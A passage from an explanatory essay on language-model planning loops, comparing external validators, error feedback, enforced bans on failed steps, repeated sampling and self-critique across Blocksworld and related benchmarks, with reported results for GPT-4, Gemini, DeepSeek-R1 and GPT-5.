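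That work is about planning with actions that take time, and its method closely resembles the loop. A fast, unverified program searches, and a verified program checks the certificate it produces. The soundness argument for plans also applies to certificates, and the searcher could in principle be a language model. A loop could prompt for either a plan or a certificate of impossibility, check whichever it gets, and report failure only if it has neither.

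### Valid plans that are too long

A valid plan isn't necessarily a good one, as the ten-step solution to the three-block puzzle showed. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld tasks and found that the model often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, even when part of the original arrangement could have stayed.

An accepted plan can be very wasteful. If the goal is to put a block that sits beside a tower of ten on top of it, two steps are enough. A plan that first takes the tower apart and rebuilds it needs 38, and VAL accepts both. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, and they know of no method that relies on generation alone and guarantees the best plan. They say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

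You can push the loop towards shorter plans by adding a critic that rejects any plan that isn't shorter than the best one so far. If the best plan has ten steps, the next must have nine or fewer. Eventually the loop will time out without finding a shorter plan, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

To show that a plan is the shortest, you have to show that no shorter plan works. This is easy for the three-block puzzle. Every block has to move at least once, since C must come off A, B must go onto C, and A must go onto B. Each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down, so every plan has at least six steps. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes how a planner can write such arguments in a standard form, giving a lower bound on plan cost that an existing proof checker, VeriPB, can verify. An accepted plan from a language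 model comes with no such bound, even when it is the shortest.

### Forbidding a mistake, or asking the model not to repeat it

Repeating a mistake wastes an attempt, and some older methods make repeats impossible. In SAT modulo theories, when a guess fails because x < y, y < z and z < x can't all be true, the solver rules out every combination that makes all three true. With 20 true-or-false statements, that is one eighth of about a million combinations. The number of combinations is finite and each failed guess reduces it, so the search has to end.

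Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a 2006 method for generating programs, works similarly. One component proposes a program, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program gives a wrong answer. Later candidates must then handle that input correctly. *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) describes a version that also generalises each counterexample into a restriction on how the program may be written, so that a single failure rules out many candidates.

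*Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) tests a language model as the proposer in Blocksworld. In its six-block example, the fifth step of the model's first plan picked up block 2 from the table, but block 2 was on block 3. The solver Z3 identified the first five steps as faulty. The next prompt listed those steps and stated that any plan beginning with them was incorrect. The model's second plan correctly took block 2 off block 3 and was valid.

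That message is logically very strong, because once a step can't be carried out, no later step can make the plan valid. The three-block puzzle has 18 possible actions, counting each choice of blocks separately, and so about 34 million sequences of six steps. "Pick up A" is illegal as a first step, which rules out the 1.9 million sequences that begin with it.

But nothing prevents the model from writing the same five steps again. Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, say that such an instruction "gives absolutely no formal guarantees". In GPT-4's run with the tower of four blocks, the sixth draft repeated the faulty nine-step opening of the fourth but had two more steps at the end. A ban on that opening would have blocked the sixth draft before GPT-4 finished writing it, while a ban on the fourth draft's exact text would not have blocked it, because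 of the two extra steps.

Egolf and Tripakis enforce such bans for programs. They use a language model to help write small functions, such as one that adds a number to the end of a list. Suppose an unfinished function returns an empty list whenever its input is empty. Adding 3 to an empty list then gives an empty list, which violates the requirement that the result contain the new number, however the function is completed. The search therefore discards the unfinished function and all its possible completions. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the search sets the probability of the refuted choice to zero so that the model can't return to it.

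If the model gives zero probability to a step that the solution needs, the search never tries that step and is therefore incomplete. To prevent this, Egolf and Tripakis add a small amount of probability to every permitted step. When four steps are permitted, a step the model had ruled out gets a probability of about 2%. They also limit the size and shape of the functions, and they acknowledge that some of these limits could exclude a correct function.

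With Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the method solved 30 of 32 test problems. Its best version without a language model solved 22, so the model's guidance added eight problems to what symbolic search solved on its own. That version is a fairer baseline than Qwen2.5 alone, which solved none.

This approach needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models. *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026) describes Certificate-Driven Evolutionary Search (CDES), which enforces restrictions from outside the model. CDES rewrites parts of Geant4, a toolkit that physicists use to simulate particles, to run on graphics processors. When a candidate program fails, CDES records a certificate, which lists the choices that conflicted, the requirement they broke and the evidence. After checking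 the restriction that follows from the certificate, CDES rejects or repairs any later candidate that makes the same combination of choices, even if the language model keeps proposing it.

In a test on settings for running the programs, certificate feedback raised the share of candidates that passed the required correctness checks from 55% to 90%. The total bill for the language model rose by almost half, but the cost per passing candidate fell by about 11%. All the reported shares are multiples of 5%, so the number of candidates was probably small. The test compared results with and without certificates, which also go into the model's prompt, so it can't separate the effect of enforcing the restrictions from the effect of telling the model about them. The candidates were programs and their settings, so showing a similar gain for plans would need its own experiment.

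A mistaken objection does more harm when it is enforced as a ban, because the ban permanently removes valid answers, whereas the model may ignore a mistaken objection in a backprompt. CDES uses the idea of learning from conflicts, which comes from SAT solvers, but a failed CDES run isn't presented as proof that no solution exists.

A simple form of enforcement for plans would be to check each action as the model writes it and block any whose preconditions aren't met. This would be a forward search in which the language model suggests what to try next, which is already close to a classical planner. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro instead gives its guidance in advance by writing a heuristic, a short program that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A planner then uses the heuristic on every task in the domain.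 Gemini gets ordinary backprompts while it is working on the heuristic. If a checker finds a state where the heuristic would leave the planner stuck, the next prompt includes that state and all the earlier attempts, but Gemini can still repeat one of them.

Across 30 runs in ten domains, Gemini needed an average of 3.4 attempts, and every run produced a heuristic that passed on all the training tasks, although the checker also counted a task as passed if it found no fault within 30 seconds. The effect of a bad heuristic depends on the search method. Hill climbing, which moves only to states that look better than the current one, can get stuck and miss a plan that exists. Greedy best-first search eventually returns to the states it has put off, so it will still find a plan if there is one, though a bad heuristic can make it very slow.

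## Does the critique help, or only the chance to try again?

When a plan passes after several rejections, the validator's objections may have helped, but each rejection also gave the language model another attempt, and extra attempts can raise the chance of success on their own. To separate the two effects, you need a second loop that makes the same number of attempts, or costs the same, but never shows the model the objections.

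### Five kinds of feedback

The second draft for the three-block puzzle put A on B at step 4 and then tried to pick up B from underneath. A backprompt about that draft could contain any of the following:

| Feedback | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | The original task again, without the draft |
| Bare rejection | "Your plan is invalid." |
| First error | "Step 5 needs B to be clear." |
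| All errors | "Step 5 needs B to be clear. Step 6 needs the hand to be holding B. The plan does not put B on C." |
| Suggested repair | "Put B on C before you put A on B." |

The list of all errors is hardly more informative than the first error alone, because the last two errors follow from the first. The list also depends on how the checking program handles a failed step. Here it skips step 5 and continues with the hand empty. If it instead treated step 5 as successful, step 6 could run, both goal facts would be true, and the list would contain only one error.

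Apart from the first kind, feedback also brings history into the prompt, since "step 5" means nothing without the plan it refers to. Suppose the task takes *P* tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), each plan *A* and each objection *F*. If every prompt repeats all the earlier plans and objections, *k* rounds use

*k*(*P* + *A*) + (*A* + *F*) × *k*(*k* − 1)/2

tokens in total. The model reads the first plan and its objection again in each of the *k* − 1 later rounds, the second pair in *k* − 2 rounds, and so on, which is where the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comes from. With invented but plausible sizes of 600, 100 and 50 tokens, the totals are:

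| Rounds | No history | Latest plan only | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,500 | 4,100 | 5,000 |
| 15 | 10,500 | 12,600 | 26,250 |
| 50 | 35,000 | 42,350 | 218,750 |

So if all tokens cost the same, fifteen rounds with full history cost as much as 37 independent attempts.

### Fifteen rounds with GPT-4

Stechly and colleagues compared most of these options on GPT-4, with 100 problems in each of four domains. Besides Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, they used the Game of 24 (combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24) and graph colouring (colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match). A sound program checked every answer, and the feedback loops stopped after 15 rounds. In the sampling runs, GPT-4 got the original prompt each time, with no history of earlier attempts. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

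| Domain | One attempt | Bare rejection | First error | All errors | 15 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |

Stechly and colleagues see "very little difference" between the levels of feedback and attribute most of the improvement to having enough guesses and a sound verifier. That fits three of the rows, where the levels differ by four problems or fewer, but not Blocksworld, where the model solved 27 more problems when told its first error than when given a bare rejection. With 100 problems, a gap that size is very unlikely to be chance. The first-error loop also solved at least 15 problems that 25 samples missed. Drawing 37 samples would probably not have closed that gap, since going from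 15 to 25 had added only four solved problems.

Across the four domains, GPT-4 solved 144 of the 400 problems with bare rejections and 145 with 15 independent samples. Showing it all its wrong answers and telling it that they were wrong was no better than asking again. It solved 170 with first-error feedback and 172 with 25 samples, but these totals don't show what happened in Blocksworld.

Why Blocksworld? My best guess would be a poor substitute for an experiment, but the messages themselves differ in a way that may matter.

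In Blocksworld, the model can act on the objection "B is not clear" by moving whatever sits on B. In the Game of 24, learning that an expression equals 15 gives almost no information about which expression equals 24. In graph colouring, changing the colour of one of two clashing points can easily create a clash somewhere else. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld, so its objections carry the same information, but they are worded differently. For example, "succumb" is impossible because "pain object" is not true. GPT-4 apparently couldn't work out a repair from objections like this.

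A validator can be right to reject an answer but give a misleading reason. In one printed run, GPT-4 had to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6, which can be done by multiplying them all together. Its third answer contained a correct expression, (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, but broke the instructions by putting a sentence of explanation first. The feedback was that the expression was malformed. GPT-4 then dropped the "× 1", which made the answer wrong, and failed three more times before it succeeded.

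The sampling runs still depend heavily on the checker. When Stechly and colleagues used the checker to find a correct answer among 15 samples, GPT-4 solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems. When they took the most common answer instead, it solved 42%, about the same as with one attempt.

An earlier pilot had similar results on feedback. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds on each of 50 Blocksworld problems. It solved 74% when told only that a plan was wrong, 86% when told the first error and 86% when told all the errors. They concluded that the level of detail made little difference, but the 12-point gap is only six problems, so the pilot was too small to show whether detail helps. GPT-4 also needed fewer rounds when told the first error, an average of 4.2 compared with 5.4 when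 told only that the plan was wrong. The pilot's "no feedback" condition was a single attempt, which solved 40% of 100 problems, so the pilot couldn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of retrying.

### Where the extra attempts go

Fifteen samples did much less than simple arithmetic would suggest. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance on every attempt at every Blocksworld problem, the chance of failing 15 times in a row would be 0.6¹⁵, or about 0.05%, and it would have solved 99.95% of the problems. It solved 68%. The other domains fall short in the same way:

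| Domain | 15 samples, if all problems were equally hard | 15 samples, actual | Rough chance per attempt on the problems left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.95% | 68% | 1.3% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 46% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Graph colouring | 93% | 40% | 0.7% |
| Game of 24 | 54% | 28% | 2.1% |

This happens because some problems are harder than others, and the easy ones tend to be solved first. The last column gives a rough estimate of GPT-4's chance of solving a remaining problem on each attempt, based on the additional problems it solved between 15 and 25 samples. In Blocksworld, for example, GPT-4 made ten more attempts at each of the 32 unsolved problems and solved four, a success rate of about 1.3% per attempt. The estimates are rough because the counts are small.

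In the Game of 24, the chance falls less steeply, from 5% to about 2%, and more sampling keeps helping for longer. With 150 samples per problem, GPT-4 solved 70%. Tree of Thoughts had solved 74% of the same problems at a similar cost. In that method, the model proposes and rates partial solutions, and an ordinary search program selects which to extend.

On easy problems, another attempt helps nearly as much as an explanation of the error. Explanations are worth adding for problems that repeated sampling rarely solves, and in Blocksworld the first-error messages helped with those problems.

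### Changing the loop around the message

Gundawar and colleagues tried several changes to their loop, mostly on calendar scheduling with GPT-4o-mini. Telling the model only that its plan was rejected consistently did worse than giving it full feedback, but giving it just the first objection did about as well as giving it the complete list. This matches the Blocksworld results. They ran the model at temperature zero, so they had no sampling loop to compare with.

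Including earlier failed plans in the prompt helped, but adding the critics' comments on those plans made no significant difference. The objection to the latest plan seems to matter more than objections to old ones. Removing duplicates from the list of failed plans worsened results, although the duplicates add no information about which plans to avoid.

Asking for several candidate schedules each time produced a much larger gain, raising success from 61.6% to 87.4% after ten rounds. But each rejected candidate led to a new prompt for several more, turning the loop into a tree. With two candidates per prompt, ten levels could need as many as 1,023 calls to the model, compared with ten for the ordinary loop. Calendar scheduling also has few possible answers, so a search that tries enough of them will find one that works. Adding "Think step-by-step" to the prompt raised success to 68.5% without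 extra rounds.

Deleting rejected hotels from the prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate by 15 points in the travel loop. Unlike the other changes, this one doesn't require the model to understand or remember an objection to a hotel, because the hotel is no longer listed. GPT-4o-mini barely gained from the deletions, which suggests that bad hotel choices were not its main obstacle.

### Do stronger models use feedback better?

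Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, gave three models up to five rounds of feedback. VAL checked each plan, and a second program inferred which goal the plan seemed to be heading for and reported any mismatch. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 that writes out long reasoning before it answers, gained far more in Mystery Blocksworld than the two older models:

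| Model | Blocksworld, direct | Blocksworld, with feedback | Mystery, direct | Mystery, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100.0% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

Extra attempts alone could explain DeepSeek-R1's rise from 43% to 66%, so the rise doesn't show that it understood objections the other models couldn't use. The direct runs had one attempt and the feedback runs had several, but no run allowed extra attempts without feedback. GPT-4 had improved from 40% to 68% in ordinary Blocksworld just by sampling 15 times, although DeepSeek-R1's rise took fewer rounds.

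Part of the Blocksworld gain may come from how the task is worded. In a separate breakdown by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o started at 53.3%, rose to 55.0% when the prompt described the PDDL rules in English, and reached 69.5% with feedback as well. Feedback and the extra attempts together therefore added 14.5 points here instead of 34. For Claude 3.5, the English descriptions helped slightly more than the feedback.

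*Feedback Friction* has a better control, though its tasks are maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with either a bare "the answer is wrong" or comments from GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer. A filter removed the final answer from the comments. On 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick solved 14 with bare rejections and 22 with detailed comments. Both conditions allowed ten attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. However, the comments were more like a tutor's than like VAL's output, so the result is better evidence about suggested repairs than about lists of errors.

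Even with this help, every model scored lower than it would have if it had used all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues classified the remaining errors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model in early 2025, on four of the benchmarks. In 63% to 100% of these errors, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to use it. The models also made poor use of feedback that told them only that an answer was wrong. On a four-option question, anyone who never repeats a rejected answer must be right by the fourth attempt, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

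Raising the temperature gave more varied answers but little improvement. A stricter method worked better. The model wrote 25 answers in each round, and a program threw out any that had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. This is a simple version of the enforced bans in the previous section. The models still fell short. Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps, and found none. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

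Whether stronger models benefit more from feedback depends partly on how the benefit is measured. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares second attempts at chat answers with and without a user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised a small model's rate of fixing the problem from 26% to 53% and a large model's from 70% to 89%. The small model gained more percentage points, but feedback fixed 63% of the cases that the large model would otherwise have missed, compared with 36% for the small model. By that measure, the large model used feedback better and gained fewer points because it had less left to fix.

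### Corrections collected in advance

A validator's objections to one plan can also help the model solve other problems. Kumar and Cohen let a model attempt 60 practice problems, found the first illegal step in each plan and added the correct answer for that step to the prompt. In a maze, a correction might be that the only legal moves from cell (3, 4) are north and south. The model then attempts each new problem once, using the finished prompt and no validator.

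With DeepSeek V3, the corrections raised success from 33% to 89% on the small grid with walls and from 48% to 66% in Blocksworld. Kumar and Cohen also tested a prompt that alternates reasoning with actions. Letting the model consult a checker on each action during the test raised that prompt's success only from 41% to 45% on the grid and from 45% to 51% in Blocksworld. The starting prompts were different, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but the corrections needed no checker at test time. They also took up about 2,000 characters, whereas 20,000 characters of complete worked solutions to similar grid problems produced 9% success.

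The gains could have come simply from having more examples in the prompt, so Kumar and Cohen tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on mazes with correct examples from randomly chosen states. When the prompt included a map, these examples worked nearly as well as corrections of the first error in each plan, with success rates of 51% and 57%. Without a map, the rates were 8% and 30%. Corrections of the last error did worse than corrections of the first, with or without a map. When half the corrections were deliberately wrong, success with a map fell from 55% to 35%, which shows that the model was using their content.

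### Comparisons at equal cost

Researchers have run similar controls outside planning. *GraphInstruct* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini on generating graphs that meet a list of constraints, always with three rounds. The average quality score was 0.749 when nothing checked the answers, 0.795 with a pass-or-fail verdict, 0.802 when the feedback named the type of constraint that failed, and 0.810 with full details. The verdict alone accounts for three quarters of the improvement. The paper nevertheless calls the richness of the error signal the main factor, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

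Some studies of program repair and theorem proving replace the real error report with placebo feedback, a message that lacks the report's information. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) describes their results as mixed. Some found that real feedback beats a placebo when a model is repairing a failed answer, but did not show that repair beats starting afresh. Others found no confirmed advantage. One study of small code models found that the failed program can hinder the model because its next attempt stays too close to the last one.

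*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) has the best cost figures for planning. Its method, Mind Evolution, keeps a population of plans, and a program scores each one and lists its faults. The model reads up to five of these plans with their faults, analyses what went wrong, and writes a new plan, which it then revises over a few turns. Higher-scoring plans are more likely to be selected for the model to read. Lee and colleagues compared this method with independent sampling and with ten separate threads of up to 80 revisions each. All three methods used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, and could try at most 800 plans per problem. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

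| Task | Independent samples | Long revision threads | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 55.6%, $0.47 | 82.8%, $2.75 | 95.6%, $0.29 |
| Trip planning | 77.2%, $0.10 | 74.4%, $3.23 | 96.2%, $0.17 |
| Meeting planning | 69.4%, $0.39 | 62.0%, $2.53 | 85.0%, $0.52 |

The long revision threads, which are closest to the ordinary loop, solved fewer problems than independent sampling on two of the three tasks and cost at least six times as much. Their history also makes the input much longer. On TravelPlanner, the average call in a revision thread had about 127,000 tokens of input, compared with about 9,400 for an independent sample. Mind Evolution uses the same kind of feedback but spreads it over many short conversations and drops weak plans, so a bad early idea doesn't dominate later ones.

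Lee and colleagues also tested the method on TravelPlanner with parts of it switched off. Without the written list of faults, and with a simpler way of replacing weak plans, it solved 76.1% of the requests. Adding the list back raised this to 91.1%, or 27 more requests out of 180. The program's scores decided which plans became parents in both versions, so the 15-point gain is what the written list added to the scores. An earlier step in the same series, having the model analyse a plan before rewriting it, added 25 points without the list.

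Written feedback may help more on TravelPlanner than it usually does. Lee and colleagues suspect that independent sampling does badly there because the request leaves out some of the rules, such as returning to the starting city and never visiting the same restaurant twice. The model can learn those rules only from the list of faults, so some of the benefit comes from information that could have been in the first prompt. On the trip planning task, where the request states the cities, the dates and the available flights, independent sampling did slightly better than the long revision threads at about a thirtieth of the cost.

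## Can the language model check its own plans?

In the comparisons so far, a program outside the language model usually decided whether an answer was right, but for many tasks nobody has written such a program. One alternative is self-critique, in which the same model proposes a plan and then checks it in response to a second prompt. The loop stops when the model approves the plan. GPT-4 was bad at this in 2023. Later models are much better, and on short plans some are nearly as accurate as VAL.

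### Why checking might be easier

One argument for self-critique is that finding a plan can be very hard, while checking one is usually easy, so a model that often fails to find a valid plan might still recognise one. Self-critique can also be used where there is no validator. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, call it unrealistic to assume that a perfect checker will be available for most planning tasks.

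Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that the difference in difficulty between finding a plan and checking one is a fact about algorithms. On Kambhampati's account, a language model does "approximate retrieval", rebuilding a likely answer word by word from patterns in its training text, without searching for a plan or simulating one. If it answers "find a plan" and "is this plan valid?" in the same way, there is no reason to expect the second answer to be better. People sometimes catch their own mistakes, but Kambhampati sees no basis for assuming that language models do the same.

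I think this reply is right about the complexity argument but doesn't settle the practical question. A model can run the efficient algorithm, even if unreliably, by writing out the simulation one step at a time.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can learn to verify longer plans than those it was trained on. It proves that this is possible for a large class of domains, under a formal model of training. One sufficient condition is that every effect of an action changes something. Blocksworld meets this condition. For example, a block can be picked up only when the hand is empty, so making "hand empty" false is always a change.

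Under that condition, checking a fact only takes counting. In the second draft for the three-block puzzle, B is clear at the start (1), no step makes it clear again (0), and stacking A on B makes it not clear (−1). The total is 0, so picking up B at step 5 is illegal.

Counting fails in domains where an action can have no effect. Suppose a plan puts a red ball in a bag, puts in a red ball again, and then removes all the red ones. Subtracting one removal from two additions wrongly implies that a red ball is still in the bag. To get the right answer, you have to find the last action that added or removed red balls. Sarrof and colleagues prove that their guarantee doesn't extend to all domains of this kind. Their theorems are about judging a plan directly, so they don't establish what a model can do when it writes out every state along the way.

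### GPT-4 as its own critic

In a 2023 pilot, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 both write and check plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, with up to 15 rounds per problem. The checking prompt contained the rules, the problem and the plan, but did not specify the form of the critique. GPT-4 solved 55% of the problems this way, compared with 40% in a single attempt and 88% when the external validator VAL checked its plans.

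GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, but only 54 of those were valid. It passed 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, or 84%. That rate overstates the chance that GPT-4 would pass any given invalid plan, because the loop continues after a rejection and most of the invalid plans GPT-4 caught never became final plans. The runs averaged 3.48 rounds, which means about 348 plans in total and about 256 rejections. If nearly all the rejected plans were invalid, GPT-4 passed roughly 13% of the invalid plans it saw. For someone using the loop, it matters more that 41% of the approved plans didn't work.

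Stechly and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the critic in their four domains. They measured its verdicts separately, on 500 proposed answers in most domains and 4,100 in the Game of 24.

| Domain | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 0.5% | 97.1% |
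| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 10.4% | 20.7% |

The Blocksworld rate of 18.6% is consistent with the rough 13% from the pilot. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its overall accuracy there was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% that a program would have scored by rejecting every colouring.

GPT-4's written critiques were also poor. In graph colouring, they cited connections that weren't in the graph, and in the planning domains they were often wrong about whether a precondition held. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equals 24 but still marked it wrong.

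A false acceptance ends the run and returns an invalid plan, so the loop is no longer sound. More rounds don't help, because each further invalid draft could also be wrongly accepted. A false rejection discards a valid plan and adds a false objection to the next prompt, which can lead the model away from the right answer. In graph colouring, GPT-4 found a correct colouring on its first attempt for 16 of the 100 graphs, but it rejected nearly all the correct colourings it produced, and by round 15 it usually had a worse answer. A loop that returns nothing when the budget runs out would have reported a failure instead of a wrong colouring.

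### Making the model simulate the plan

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the checking prompt. They include the PDDL domain file and tell the model to go through the plan one action at a time. For each action, the model looks up the preconditions, checks whether they hold, applies the action and writes down the resulting state. It then declares the plan correct, wrong or short of the goal. The model is following VAL's procedure in text. If it finds a fault, the draft plan and the critique are added to the next prompt, for up to ten rounds.

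Most of the experiments used an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. VAL scored the final plans. In separate runs, VAL also replaced the model as critic, which shows how much a perfect checker would have added.

| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
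| Logistics (parcels, trucks and planes) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid (a robot, rooms and keys) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

On the small Blocksworld problems, taking a majority vote of five critiques raised the score to 89.3%. Two other models also improved on these problems, GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, improved modestly in Logistics but not in Blocksworld.

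I think the Mystery Blocksworld row is the most interesting. With voting, self-critique reached 37.8%, the same as with VAL, so a perfect checker would have added nothing. Gemini had trouble producing valid plans but could judge them well enough, as the "checking is easier" argument predicts. In the same domain, GPT-4 had rejected 97% of the correct plans.

The two groups' results differ partly because of the models, but much of the difference comes from the prompt. Bohnet and colleagues removed their instructions piece by piece on Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks. The full prompt reached 79.5%. Without the domain file the score fell to 74.4%, and without the numbered steps as well it fell to 64.0%. A prompt that only asked the model to reason through the plan to verify it scored 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% of the first attempt. When they gave Gemini the earlier group's prompts,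 self-critique added less than a point in ordinary English (18.5% to 19.2%) but 26 points in PDDL with room for reasoning.

Most of the remaining errors were false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. One printed example suggests how a bad plan could be accepted. The model rejects three successive drafts for a five-block problem, each at the first illegal step, and then approves an eight-step plan. Its notes on that plan list block b3 as both clear and not clear after step 6. No later step depends on b3, so the verdict is still right. VAL can't make this error, because a fact is either in its record of the state or not.

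In the same example, the plan printed for review is the first rejected draft, which has twelve steps, but the approval covers the eight-step plan. This is probably a copying mistake in the paper's appendix, but a loop that made the same mistake would return an unchecked plan.

These results are weak evidence that nobody needs to build a validator, because the best prompt contains the PDDL domain file. Anyone who has that file can run VAL, which is faster, costs almost nothing and doesn't make these mistakes. The eight worked critiques in the small-Blocksworld prompt were also ones that agreed with a PDDL validator, although such examples made no difference on the larger problems (79.7% against 79.5%). The strongest evidence for self-critique therefore comes from tasks that VAL can already check. For tasks with no formal rules, the closest evidence is the 74.4% result without the domain file,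 but the planning prompt in that test still contained the rules.

### Newer models as checkers

GPT-5, released in 2025, made almost no mistakes when checking short plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether plans from the PlanBench benchmark were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time, and GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, was right 99.6% of the time. GPT-5 made about two errors in 500 plans, accepting one invalid plan and rejecting one valid plan. GPT-4o's errors were mostly rejections of valid plans. It rejected 32% of the valid plans, but 97% of the plans it accepted were valid.

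Ramani and colleagues tried to improve on such verdicts by having the language model translate each plan into a formal description, which a program called a model checker then tested. This did worse than simply asking the language model. GPT-5 scored 95.9%, leaving out the 6.9% of plans for which the translation gave no verdict, and GPT-4o fell to 52.1%. A formal check covers only the translation, and some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully matching the original plan.

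Some recent judges do less well. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, used GPT-5-mini to decide whether GPT-5.4's plans matched a reference answer. They ran the judge three times on the same plans, so any difference between runs came from the judge. The highest and lowest success rates differed by 12 points on meeting planning and by an average of 6.8 points over seven tasks. La Malfa and colleagues also warn that a judge may be unable to solve the task it is judging, which is a concern when a small model grades a larger one.

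Outside planning, the record of self-correction is mixed. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares self-correction with outside feedback in arithmetic, common-sense questions, planning and code. Self-correction often made results worse, while outside or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every case listed. Models do seem able to learn to check solutions, however. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training on self-verification made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and the skill carried over to another model's solutions. The tests were on general reasoning, so results may differ for plans.

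### What a high score leaves open

Kambhampati's group was right about GPT-4, but the broader claim that language models can't check plans no longer holds. The remaining disagreement is about how far a model's approval of a plan can be trusted.

The 99.6% accuracy comes from one test on PlanBench plans, which are short. A model that writes out every state can lose track at each step, so its accuracy might be a good deal lower on a plan with hundreds of steps. The soundness argument for VAL doesn't depend on plan length or on any test set. The loop also selects for the checker's mistakes, because it keeps producing drafts until one is approved. This is how GPT-4 could pass perhaps 13% of invalid plans and still end up with 41% of its approved plans invalid. A small error rate may be acceptable for a holiday itinerary, but if a plan moves heavy machinery, you'd want to know that the rate is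 zero under the domain model you wrote down.

A generator and a checker from the same model may also make the same mistakes. If a model wrongly treats a block as clear after another block goes on top of it, it will write plans that depend on this error and then approve them. Voting helps only with mistakes that vary from one critique to the next. In the DeepMind experiments, requiring two approvals instead of one raised the score from 79.7% to 84.5%, so some mistakes did vary. Five votes gave a score of 84.6%, which may mean that most of the remaining mistakes were consistent across critiques.

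*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* comes closest to testing this directly. Its agents acted one step at a time, and an illegal action ended the run. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed each action first, with the same history and no way to look up the current state. On solvable tasks, this critic rejected enough actions that 15% of runs used up their budget on proposals and rejections, compared with 0.6% without it. But it missed enough illegal actions that they still ended 66% of runs, compared with 67% without it.

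That looks like a blind spot shared by the planner and the critic, but the models could equally just be weak at checking plans. They were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, none of them trained for long reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require comparing critics of equal accuracy, one from the same model as the planner and one from a different model, to see which catches more of the planner's errors. None of these studies made that comparison.

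### Critics that advise and don't decide

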